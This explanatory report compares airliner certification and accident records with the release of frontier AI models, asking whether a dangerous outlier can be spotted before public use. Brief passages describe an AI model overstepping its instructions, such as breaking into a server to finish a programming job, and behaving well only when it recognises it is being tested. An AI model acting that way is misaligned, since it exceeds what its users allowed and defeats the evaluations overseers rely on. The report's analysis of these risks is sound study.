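# Predicting at release whether a new AI model is a dangerous outlier among its peers

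## What a regulator would have to predict on release day

Every few months, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new general-purpose AI model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. Before each release, someone has to judge whether the model is safe enough for the public to use. Most earlier models caused little serious harm for the amount people used them, so a prediction that the next one will be similar will usually be right. The difficulty is identifying the rare exception before the public has used the model at all.

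Aviation regulators have made decisions like this for decades. They approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers. Most approved designs have had good safety records, but a few did far worse than other aircraft of their time, and some of those had fatal accidents within months of entering service.

A *dangerous outlier* is an aircraft type or AI model whose underlying rate of serious harm, per unit of use, is far above that of its peers. (An *aircraft type* is a certified airliner design, such as the DC-10, including all the aircraft built to it.) The threshold is a matter of choice, and could be, for example, ten times the peer rate. The underlying rate would become clear only over very long use, and on release day there is no record of use from which to estimate it.

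A regulator would also have to define "serious harm". For airliners the usual measure is the *hull loss*, an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economical repair. AI has no equally settled measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes in its definition of severe harm a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. This threshold is high enough that a crash that killed 45 people would not meet it on deaths alone. A model could also do a great deal of damage through many small incidents, each far below the threshold.

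### Three ways of being an outlier

The simplest kind of outlier does ordinary harm at an unusually high rate. Suppose that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, typically wipe out a user's files once in a million tasks, and that a new one does it ten times in a million. If people give the new agent a million tasks a day, its developer should expect about ten complaints on the first day instead of one. Airliners accumulate use much more slowly. Suppose that an ordinary type of airliner has one hull loss per million departures and a dangerous type has ten. Over the first 100,000 departures, the expected number of losses is 0.1 for the ordinary type and 1 for the dangerous one. If accidents strike independently, the ordinary type has about a 90% chance of having no losses in that period, and the dangerous type still has a 37% chance.

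Other outliers carry a small chance of very large harm. If each of a model's peers has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a disaster that kills a thousand people, and the new model has a 1 in 100 chance, the new model's expected toll is ten deaths a year, compared with a tenth of a death for each peer. But 99 times out of 100, the new model will finish its first year with the same clean record as its peers. Counting accidents is therefore nearly useless, and anyone who wants to identify such a model has to argue from what it can do and how a disaster might happen.

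Some hidden defects show only after long use. A crack in a fuselage may grow slightly each time the crew pressurises the cabin and cause no trouble for thousands of flights before the fuselage fails. Similarly, an AI agent might work properly on hour-long jobs but go wrong on jobs that last three weeks. In such cases the early record is misleading, because the harm rate starts low and climbs, and a good first year makes people more confident while the danger is growing. The only remedy before release is a test that simulates long use. Aircraft manufacturers run fatigue tests on the ground, which *Aircraft certification*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists among the ways to show that a structure meets the rules.

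### How an airliner reaches service

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer first presents the project and applies. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet, and adds special conditions for features that existing rules don't cover. Next, the manufacturer drafts plans for which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will show compliance with each rule. While the manufacturer gets its factory ready, the FAA audits the company's quality controls.

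Testing is the most demanding phase. The manufacturer supplies engineering data and flies the aircraft, while the FAA inspects the prototypes and oversees its own flight tests. The manufacturer also submits *safety assessments*, which list possible failures and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. For example, it might estimate how many times all hydraulic pressure would be lost per hundred million flight hours and class the result as catastrophic. If the FAA finds that the design meets the safety rules, it issues a *type certificate*. A separate production certificate covers the factory, and after that airlines can start carrying passengers.

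The FAA estimates that certification takes five to nine years for a new aircraft type and three to five for a *derivative*, a new version approved as a change to an already certified design. The Boeing 737 MAX was a derivative. Boeing applied in January 2012, and the FAA finished certifying it in March 2017.

No new type of airliner may enter operation without a certificate, so the regulator can stop one by withholding it. According to EASA, foreign authorities validate each other's certificates, so European regulators also review American designs. But much of the detailed checking happens inside the manufacturer. Federal law lets the FAA delegate tasks to qualified organisations, so some of the people who perform FAA functions work for the company that wants the certificate. The FAA rejects the description of this as self-certification and says that it stays directly involved with anything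 new. In 2022 it also required these companies to investigate and report any interference with such employees.

A type certificate records that an aircraft design complies with the rules. A compliant design could still be an outlier, crashing ten times as often as its contemporaries, if the rules miss important failures or the estimates in the safety assessments are poor.

### How an AI model reaches the public

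A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data and practice tasks. OpenAI takes a model through three stages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Researchers first train and test the model in isolation. Employees then use it for real work, with access to the internet and the company's source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to the public. Both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review between stages.

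Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and publishes a *system card*, a developer's report on a model's tests at release. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work on the company's premises to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment, meaning how far the models behave as their developers intend.

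The power to stop a release lies mostly with the developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) wrote that this committee can delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. The company has also committed not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds the level that the company itself has set as acceptable.

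The US government's position is less clear. An executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may therefore decline to take part.

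Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes these events as licensing in all but name. The White House denied having approved or disapproved OpenAI's release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Either way, the government has shown that it can take a model off the market. It is unclear to outsiders what a model must do to prompt this, since the government had still not published its voluntary framework when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*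 in October.

Lawmakers have considered giving such a power a firmer legal basis. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe releases and let companies contest the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill's text was not public then. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify* as trusting companies to design their own risk management while officials check their claims. Anthropic has told the state's governor that California should also be able to ask a court to block a seriously risky model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. In the European Union, providers of the most advanced models have legal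 duties under the AI Act and can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

An airliner cannot fly until a regulator approves it, but for now an American AI model is released unless its developer holds it back or a government intervenes.

### The quantities behind the judgement

*Exposure* is the amount of use over which harm could occur, measured in departures for aircraft and in conversations or tasks for AI models. An *accident rate* is the number of accidents divided by the exposure. Thirty reports of deleted files would be a rate 100 times higher over three million tasks than over three hundred million. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) records 1,047 hull losses in 998 million departures since 1959, or 1.05 per million departures.

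A new model has no accident rate of its own, so a regulator's estimate has to start from other models. The *reference class* is the group of earlier models used for the estimate, and the *base rate* is the share of that group that turned out to be dangerous outliers. If two of forty earlier models were outliers, the base rate is 5%. But suppose only ten of the forty could act on a computer without supervision, both outliers were among those ten, and the new model can do it too. With the ten as the reference class, the base rate is 20%. The new model is the same in both calculations, so the choice of reference class can matter as much as any test result.

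Base rates drawn from weaker predecessors may also be unreliable. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early paper on governing such models, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had been rated as able to do this. Tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound.

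*Propensity* is what a model tends to do when nobody forces it, while capability is what it can do. If Astra is able to break into a server, its propensity determines whether it would do so because that was the fastest way to finish an ordinary programming job. A model that can do great damage but almost never tries may be safer with careful users than a weaker one that often oversteps its instructions. One way to estimate propensity is *deployment simulation*, in which the developer has the new model respond to real conversations that people had with an earlier model and counts how often it misbehaves.

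*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates such measurements because it can change the model's behaviour. Suppose testers build a fictional company, give a model access to its email and plant evidence of fraud. If the model recognises the names and dates as invented, it may behave well, and the testers will have learned little about how it behaves outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem together with external validity, the question of whether test results carry over to real use.

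### Why aviation is the comparison

The ideal evidence on how well people predict rare bad designs would be a long list of separate designs, with a record of how much people used each one, a careful account of what went wrong, and a prediction written before the first customer used it. Aviation comes closer to this than most fields. Boeing gives accident rates for 32 types or families that have flown commercially in the past five years and names a dozen more that have left service. It has the number of departures for all of them. Official investigators examine serious accidents and publish their findings. The safety assessments contain estimates written before the aircraft entered service, so it is possible to check which were wrong.

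AI developers have much less of this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence about how risky a system is, and describes them as something the company is still building towards. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as aviation's is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The comparison with airliners is also limited because AI models can accumulate use much faster. Boeing's 747-8 has yet to reach a million departures, while a popular AI model may pass a million conversations on its first day.

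## How much accident rates differ between aircraft types

Accident rates differ about a hundredfold between some airliner designs. Boeing has published these rates every year since 1969, and its April 2026 edition, which covers 1959 to 2025, lists 4.62 hull losses per million departures for the Fokker F-28 and 0.04 for the newest version of the Airbus A320. But the F-28 belongs to a much older generation of jets, and most of the gap is not evidence that either aircraft was unusual for its time. To find out how common dangerous outliers are, a regulator would have to allow for the age of the design, who flew it and where, and luck.

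### What the table counts

Boeing's accident statistics cover commercial jets with a maximum weight above 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes). Boeing leaves out jets built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China, for lack of operational data, so an outlier among those designs would not show up. It also leaves out experimental test flights, sabotage, hijackings and military action, but counts accidents on training and maintenance test flights.

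Accidents that investigators have not yet explained are missing too. In June 2025 a Boeing 787, Air India Flight 171, crashed shortly after takeoff and 260 people died, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*. Airbus and Boeing both omitted the crash from their 2026 statistics because its cause was still unclassified. Boeing therefore reports 83 deaths for 2025 instead of 343, and the 787's rate remains zero. Such gaps can last for years. Boeing added the 2016 EgyptAir Flight 804 accident only after a recent reclassification.

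The rates are per departure because, as Boeing explains, accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, miles or the number of aircraft in service. Cruising takes up 57% of a 90-minute flight but accounts for only 10% of fatal accidents, while landing takes up 1% and accounts for 35%. A 12-hour flight has one landing, the same as a short flight, so rates per hour would make long-haul aircraft look safer than they are.

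Hull losses are also a crude measure of safety. Airbus points out that an aircraft loses value as it ages, so damage that an airline would repair on a newer aircraft can count as a hull loss on an older one. The table also doesn't separate accidents by cause. In January 2024 an Airbus A350 collided with another aircraft on a runway in Tokyo. Boeing counts this as a fatal hull loss for the A350, although all 379 people on board survived and the five people who died were on the other aircraft. Three days later a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed. That accident had much more to do with the aircraft itself, but it does not affect the MAX's rate because it was not a hull loss.

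The table below gives a selection of Boeing's figures. A fatal hull loss is one in which somebody died.

| Aircraft type | Hull losses | Hull losses per million departures | Fatal hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-28 | 42 | 4.62 | 2.31 |
| MD-11 | 11 | 3.41 | 1.86 |
| DC-10 | 28 | 2.98 | 1.28 |
| 737-100/-200 | 103 | 1.76 | 0.87 |
| DC-9 | 91 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 727 | 96 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
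| 747-400 | 11 | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| **All types** | **1,047** | **1.05** | **0.52** |
| A340 | 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| A350 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| A330 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 777 | 4 | about 0.24 | about 0.12 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| A320neo family | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 717, 747-8, 787, A220, A330neo, A380 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The 777's figures come from the previous year's edition. The 2026 chart shows the A330's rates next to the 777 as well, which must be a mistake, since four losses at that rate would mean that the 777 had fewer lifetime departures than a year before.)

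### How much luck can do

Observed accident rates would differ between aircraft types even if every type were equally safe. Suppose that 20 types all have a true rate of one hull loss per million departures and that each has flown two million times. Each type would lose two aircraft on average, but by chance about three of the 20 would lose none and one would probably lose five or more. The observed rates would then range from 0 to about 2.5 per million, and readers would presumably look for a flaw in the type with the highest rate.

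A single accident can also change how safe a whole year appears. Cirium, which supplies Boeing with departure counts for other makers' aircraft, reports in its *Airline Safety Review 2024* (2025) that 179 of the deaths in 2024 came from one crash, at Muan in South Korea on December 29. If the crash had happened three days later, Cirium would probably have called 2024 "another good year".

A loss rate of zero is particularly weak evidence that an aircraft type is safe. AirlineRatings, a website that covers airline safety, presented the types with no losses in Boeing's edition for 1959 to 2021 as the world's safest aircraft. Four of those types have since had a loss: the A350, the A320neo, the 787 and the CRJ-700 family of regional jets.

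The more a type has flown without a hull loss, the stronger the evidence that its accident rate is low. The CRJ family had made roughly 20 million flights by the end of 2024 without a hull loss. At the average rate for all types, it would have lost about 20 aircraft by then, so its record was strong evidence of a low rate. It lost two aircraft in 2025, one of them in a collision with an army helicopter near Washington, but its rate is still only 0.09 per million departures. The 747-8's clean record is weaker evidence because it has made fewer than a million departures. If it has made half a million, a type with the MD-11's accident rate would have had an 18% chance of a clean record over the same number of departures.

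A single accident can also make a small fleet's rate misleadingly high. The Tokyo collision alone gives the A350 a rate of 0.46, higher than the 737 MAX's.

Luck cannot explain the high rates at the top of the table, though. The F-28 lost 42 aircraft in about 9.1 million departures, a total inferred from its rate. At the DC-9's rate, it would have lost 13.

### Comparing aircraft of the same age

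Later jets are much safer than earlier ones. Airbus sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology. Generation 1, from 1952, had dials and gauges. Generation 2, from 1964, had better autopilots. Generation 3, from 1980, brought electronic displays and flight management computers, which made crews less likely to fly into a hillside without noticing. Generation 4 began with the A320 in 1988. In these aircraft, a computer relays the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces and can keep the aircraft within safe limits.

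Over the ten years to 2025, generation 3 aircraft had 0.44 hull losses and 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.10 and 0.04 for generation 4. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. The technology probably explains a good part of the difference, because the improvement is largest where one would expect it, in fatal accidents from loss of control in flight, which are 91% rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3. But aircraft of older designs also tend to be older themselves, and often have different owners. Nine of the 12 aircraft in Boeing's list of hull losses for 2024 were at least 30 years old.

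Outliers are much less extreme when aircraft are compared within a generation. The F-28's fairest peers are the other short-haul jets of generation 2: the 727, the DC-9 and the first 737s. Its accident rate is between 2.6 and 3.7 times theirs. With 42 losses, we can be sure that the F-28's record was bad, but the difference is far less than a hundredfold.

Judged by its whole career, the DC-10 was an ordinary large jet of its time, though it is probably the most notorious airliner of the 1970s. Its rate of 2.98 is nearly three times the all-type average, but most large jets that entered service around the same time did not do much better. The A300 has a rate of 2.69. In its edition covering the years to 2020, Boeing gave the early versions of the 747 a rate of 2.85 and a fatal hull loss rate of 1.46, slightly higher than the DC-10's 1.28. Only the Lockheed L-1011 had a clearly lower rate,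 0.74, and that figure is based on four accidents. The DC-10's reputation comes from particular crashes, including one early in its service that the manufacturer had been warned about.

A regulator at release would care most about a new type's first few years, but the generation statistics reveal little about them. Airbus plots ten-year averages and starts each curve in the generation's tenth year of service, so the first point for generation 4 appears in 1997 and averages the years since 1988. Airbus does show an industry-wide peak in accident rates in the 1960s, when jets were new and flights were few. But the generation curves can't show whether each later generation also started badly, because a decade with a terrible first year could have the same average as a steady one.

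### The MD-11

Among more modern aircraft, the MD-11, a three-engined long-haul jet, stands out most. It entered service at about the same time as four other large long-haul types: the 747-400, A340, A330 and 777. Together those four have lost 23 aircraft in about 46 million departures, or 0.5 per million. The MD-11 has lost 11 in about 3.2 million, seven times that rate.

How much the MD-11 stands out depends heavily on which aircraft it is compared with. Airbus puts the MD-11 and the 747-400 in generation 3 and the other three types in generation 4, so part of that sevenfold gap comes from general progress in cockpit technology. The MD-11's rate is about three times that of the 747-400, the other generation 3 type.

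Even the smaller gap is unlikely to be luck. The MD-11 made about a quarter of the two types' combined departures. If the types were equally safe, it should have had five or six of their 22 losses, and the chance of it having 11 or more, as it did, would be about 1%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against luck, since the MD-11 was picked for this calculation because it already looked bad.

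Freight might explain nearly all of the gap in accident rates between the MD-11 and the 747-400, or only part of it. Freighters seem to crash more often than passenger aircraft. Boeing attributes 25 of the 81 hull losses from 2016 to 2025 to cargo flights, and surely far less than a third of all departures carry only cargo. But it does not publish the number of freight departures, either overall or for each type, so the size of the effect depends on what one assumes. If freight made up 90% of the MD-11's departures and 20% of the 747-400's, a freight flight would need to be seven times as dangerous as a passenger flight to account for the whole gap. That is conceivable, because it would fit the 25 losses if freighters made about 6% of the world's departures. With shares of 80% and 25%, a freight flight would need to be 28 times as dangerous, which is very hard to believe.

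Freight work may still explain the MD-11's record, but not mainly because damaged freighters are more likely to be scrapped. Old freighters are worth little, so their owners might scrap them after damage that a passenger airline would repair, which would inflate the count of hull losses. If this were the main reason for the MD-11's record, the gap between it and the 747-400 should narrow when only fatal hull losses are counted. But six of each type's 11 hull losses were fatal, so the MD-11's fatal rate is also about three times the 747-400's.

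Operators and routes could matter even more than freight. From 2016 to 2025, airlines based in North America had 0.19 hull losses per million departures, while those based in Western and Central Africa had 11.63. The African figure is based on only six losses, but a sixtyfold difference between regions is far larger than any difference between aircraft types of the same age. A good design sold mainly to airlines with poor safety records would have a very high loss rate in the table. Boeing does not break down each type's flights by region, so correcting for this is also impossible.

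Routes do not fully determine accident rates, however. Thomas (2021), in *How safe is the Boeing 737?*, observes that 737s and A320s often use short runways and mountainous airports, and fly in countries with few navigation aids. The 737s built from the late 1990s and the original A320 family still have accident rates of only 0.16 and 0.17.

The remaining possible explanation is the design. In November 2025 the left engine of a UPS MD-11 separated from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed all three people on board and 11 on the ground. Carrying freight does not usually cause an engine to separate, but the aircraft was 34 years old, so its age or maintenance could be as much to blame as its design. That one loss raised the MD-11's rate from 3.12 to 3.41, which shows how sensitive the rate still is after three decades of service.

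The MD-11 was very probably more dangerous per flight than the 747-400. Its design may account for most of the difference or hardly any of it. Even taken at face value, an accident rate three to seven times that of its peers is below the tenfold threshold suggested earlier for a dangerous outlier.

### The disappearing record of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX did pass that threshold, though the latest table doesn't show it. The type lost one aircraft in October 2018 and a second in early 2019. Regulators then grounded it for about 20 months while Boeing redesigned its software. The count of hull losses has stayed at two ever since, so the rate has fallen in successive editions of the table as departures have accumulated. The departures below are estimates, found by dividing the losses by the rate.

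| Data up to the end of | Hull losses | Approximate departures | Hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 204,000 | 4.90 |
| 2020 | 2 | 281,000 | 7.12 |
| 2022 | 2 | 1.4 million | 1.48 |
| 2024 | 2 | 4.9 million | 0.41 |
| 2025 | 2 | 7.4 million | 0.27 |

The first two rows come from the editions Boeing published in 2019 and 2021, and the third from its *2022 Statistical Summary* (2023). In the first two editions, Boeing marked the MAX as having fewer than a million departures, a warning that the rate was still unreliable. Thomas made a similar point in January 2021, attributing the MAX's extreme figure to how few were flying when the two crashes happened.

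With so few departures, a single accident was bound to produce a high rate, so 7.12 per million departures was an imprecise estimate. But a small fleet does not make accidents more likely. The MAX's observed rate was 37 times that of its direct predecessor, the previous version of the 737, which then had a rate of 0.19. At that lower rate, 281,000 departures should have produced about 0.05 hull losses, and the MAX had two.

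By the end of 2025 the ratio had fallen to less than two, because the MAX had made about seven million departures since its redesign without a hull loss. A type as safe as the MAX's predecessor would be expected to have about one hull loss over that many flights, and would have roughly a one in three chance of having none. The redesigned MAX therefore looks like a normal modern airliner so far.

The MAX's lifetime rate of 0.27 averages the aircraft that first entered service with the modified one that returned after the grounding, and it describes neither well. This is a serious problem for estimating a base rate. Someone searching the 2026 table for types with ten times the rate of their closest peers would miss the MAX, even though it is the type whose passengers would have benefited most from a correct prediction on the day it entered service. AI developers also change their models and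 safeguards after an incident, so a lifetime average for a model could mislead in the same way.

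## What investigations found about airliners that failed early in service

An accident rate can show that an aircraft type was unusually dangerous, but not whether anyone could have known this before it carried passengers. Accident investigations are better evidence on that point, because investigators can compare what went wrong with the manufacturer's test results and internal memos. The de Havilland Comet, the Lockheed Electra, the DC-10 and the 737 MAX are especially useful cases. Each had a serious flaw that certification missed and that caused a crash or near-disaster within two years of the type entering service, followed by a fatal crash.

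### The Comet

The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service with British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) in May 1952. To make jet engines economical, de Havilland designed it to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day. The difference in pressure between the inside and outside of the cabin was about 50% greater than usual, and the structure had to be as light as possible.

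In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board, and in April another broke up near Naples, killing 21. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) concluded that the Elba aircraft's cabin had burst from metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. The same explanation fitted the Naples crash, though little of that wreckage could be recovered. De Havilland had expected a cabin to last for 10,000 pressurised flights, but the Elba aircraft had made 1,290 and the Naples aircraft 900.

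British rules required a test of the Comet's cabin at one and a third times its working pressure, and de Havilland tested it at twice the working pressure. Both the company and the regulator, the Air Registration Board, believed that a cabin that survived this would never fail from fatigue in normal use. No rule required a fatigue test, and the Comet entered service without one.

In 1953, when the Comet had been carrying passengers for over a year and concern about fatigue was growing, de Havilland repeatedly pressurised the front section of a fuselage. The skin failed at the corner of a window after about 16,000 cycles. The Comet was intended to last 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

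De Havilland had used the same section for strength tests before testing it for fatigue. The metal at the corners of the Comet's squarish windows carried far more stress than the rest of the skin. At twice the working pressure, it stretched permanently, while the metal around it sprang back when the pressure fell. This left the corners slightly compressed, so later pressurisations put them under less tension. The strength test had therefore made the section more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the production aircraft could withstand only about 1,000 flights. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by testing a version of a model that differs from the one it releases.

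After the Naples crash, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, tested a Comet that had been in ordinary service. Engineers submerged the fuselage in a tank and pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of each flight. They used water because it barely compresses, so a burst would do far less damage than with air. The Comet had already made 1,230 flights, and it failed at a window corner after the equivalent of 1,830 more. Engineers then estimated the stress at the edge of the window at 43,000 pounds per square inch, about two thirds of what the metal could bear. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that figure was an average over two or three inches of skin, so it understated the peak at the edge.

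The tank test left some doubt about whether fatigue had caused the crashes. The tested aircraft had lasted 3,060 flights in all, more than twice as many as the Elba aircraft, and the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer thought it unlikely that two others would fail so much sooner. The researchers replied that the fatigue lives of structures built to the same design can differ by a factor of nine when the stress is high, and these three differed by little more than a factor of three. A fishing boat had also trawled up a piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof, which showed fatigue beside a window. Together with the tank test, these findings are strong evidence of fatigue.

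De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's inquiry that he had known the strength tests might lengthen the section's life, but had thought the margin so large that it didn't matter. The inquiry found this reasonable, given what engineers knew then.

The misleading result of the 1953 test did the most harm after the first crash. BOAC stopped its Comet flights, and a committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator looked for causes. They thought fire was the most likely cause. The regulator's chairman wrote that modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause of the disaster". But de Havilland's engineers still believed the test had ruled out fatigue in the cabin, and nobody modified the cabin. Flights resumed on March 23, and the Naples crash happened 16 days later.

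By then Comets had flown for almost 25,000 hours, or roughly 9,000 flights if they averaged the same length as the Elba aircraft's. Two losses in 9,000 flights is about 30 times the early loss rate of the 737 MAX. (A third Comet had broken up near Calcutta in May 1953, but investigators blamed a violent storm, and the official cause has never changed.)

The government withdrew the Comet's certificate, and a redesigned version, the Comet 4, entered airline service four years later. In 1956 Britain changed its rules to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been strength-tested. The redesigns never restored public confidence, according to Bloomberg's *Back-to-Back 737 Crashes Have Few Parallels in Aviation History*.

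### The Electra

Lockheed's Electra had four turboprops, which are jet engines that drive propellers. They were much more powerful than the piston engines of earlier airliners and turned larger propellers. The Electra received its type certificate in August 1958. In September 1959 one lost its left wing over Texas, killing all 34 people on board. In March 1960 another lost its right wing over Indiana, killing 63 people. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Lockheed L-188C Electra N121US, Thursday 17 March 1960* records that the second aircraft had flown only 1,786 hours.

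The cause was a wobble called whirl mode, explained in the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US, near Cannelton, Indiana* (1961). A spinning propeller acts as a gyroscope, so when turbulence pushes it up, it swings sideways. The engine mounting resists, sending the propeller down and then to the other side, so that its hub traces a circle. On a sound mounting, the propeller wobbles about five times a second and soon settles.

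On a weakened mounting, a propeller's wobble gets wider and slower. The Electra's wing naturally twisted about 3.5 times a second and flapped about twice a second. Once the wobble slowed to about three times a second, the propeller and wing drove each other's movement. In tests, the movement could become destructive within 20 to 40 seconds. An intact mounting was safe well beyond the aircraft's maximum design speed, but one with less than about half the normal stiffness could be dangerous at cruising speed.

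The Electra had passed Lockheed's tests for flutter, the self-reinforcing vibration that can tear a wing off. When engineers repeated the tests after the crashes, they again found no flutter in an undamaged Electra at or above normal speeds. Lockheed's mistake was to consider only undamaged engine mountings. Two engineers had described whirl mode in 1938, but it had never been a danger on earlier aircraft.

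Hard landings probably did the damage. The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* explains that pilots used to piston engines cut the power well above the runway. In an Electra, the big propellers then acted as brakes and stopped blowing air over the wings, so the aircraft dropped. A hard landing could break the upper engine mount without making the engine visibly sag. Some passengers said the aircraft lost over Indiana had landed very hard in Chicago earlier that day, though others called the landing normal. The Civil Aeronautics Board was more cautious than the FAA page and did not consider it proven what sequence of events made whirl mode destructive.

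Earlier evidence suggested that Lockheed had misjudged the forces on the outer wing. During certification, it measured vibration stresses only on the inner propellers, because past experience suggested these were the critical ones. When it later tested another make of propeller, it also measured an outer one and found unacceptable stresses. Soon after the first deliveries, a Lockheed test aircraft flew into turbulence during a high-speed dive and came back with a buckled wing. Airlines had to fly more slowly until Lockheed reinforced the wings. An engineer who knew all this had good reason to distrust the calculations for the outer wing, but the evidence did not indicate whirl mode.

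The FAA never grounded the Electra. Three days after the second crash, it cut the maximum cruising speed from 324 to 275 knots. Both aircraft had probably been flying at close to 275 knots when they broke up, so five days later the FAA lowered the limit to 225. It also ordered airlines to inspect every Electra's wings within 30 days and to stop using the autopilot.

This was a gamble, since nobody yet knew the cause, but it was a better one than returning the Comet to service. Each of the Comet's modifications dealt with only one suspected cause. Flying more slowly reduces the forces on the whole aircraft, so it was likely to help against most kinds of structural failure, including whirl mode.

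According to the encyclopedia article *Lockheed Electra wing failure investigation*, Lockheed announced the cause in May 1960 after wind-tunnel tests with NASA. The company strengthened the engine mountings and wings at a cost of $25 million, and the FAA lifted the speed limits in January 1961. No Electra has since crashed because of whirl mode. In 1964 the FAA changed its rules to require manufacturers to consider flutter that could occur after an engine mount failed.

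### The DC-10

The DC-10's flaw was simpler, and a test exposed it more than a year before certification. Many aircraft doors fit into the frame from the inside, so cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, and only their latches held them against the pressure. If a door came open in flight, air would rush out of the cargo hold while the cabin above stayed pressurised. The cabin floor, which carried the control cables to the tail, would then collapse.

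In May 1970, during a pressure test on the ground, a cargo door blew open and the floor collapsed. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the workers who had closed the door. It added a small vent that was meant to stay open unless the latches had closed properly, because the aircraft could not pressurise with the vent open. But the linkage was so weak that a baggage handler who pushed hard enough on the handle could shut the vent even though the latches had not closed.

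Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, had also seen the danger. In 1969 it drafted an analysis of how the doors might fail, including sequences that could destroy the aircraft. McDonnell Douglas, which dealt with the FAA, submitted an analysis that did not include these sequences.

The DC-10 entered service in August 1971. Ten months later, a cargo door blew off an American Airlines flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the controls, but the crew landed in Detroit and all 67 people on board survived. About two weeks later, Dan Applegate, a senior Convair engineer, wrote a memo to his managers. He thought DC-10 cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next 20 years, and expected that this would usually destroy the aircraft. The managers did not dispute the danger but decided not to press McDonnell Douglas about it, partly because Convair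 might then have to pay for the changes. The memo became public through lawsuits after the next accident.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, recommended a door that could not appear locked when it wasn't, and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The FAA could have issued an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to modify the aircraft. Instead, its head accepted the manufacturer's promise to deal with the door through service bulletins, which airlines did not have to follow.

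In March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew off shortly after takeoff from Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas had built this aircraft before the Windsor accident but delivered it afterwards. The company had recorded the door's locking mechanism as reinforced, but workers had not reinforced it.

After the Paris crash, the FAA made changes to the DC-10's door compulsory, and it later required floors in all wide-body jets to survive a sudden loss of pressure below. The door caused no further crashes, but the DC-10 had other disasters. In 1979, according to Bloomberg, an engine came off during takeoff and all 271 people on board died, after which the FAA grounded the fleet. Even so, the DC-10's lifetime loss rate was ordinary for its time.

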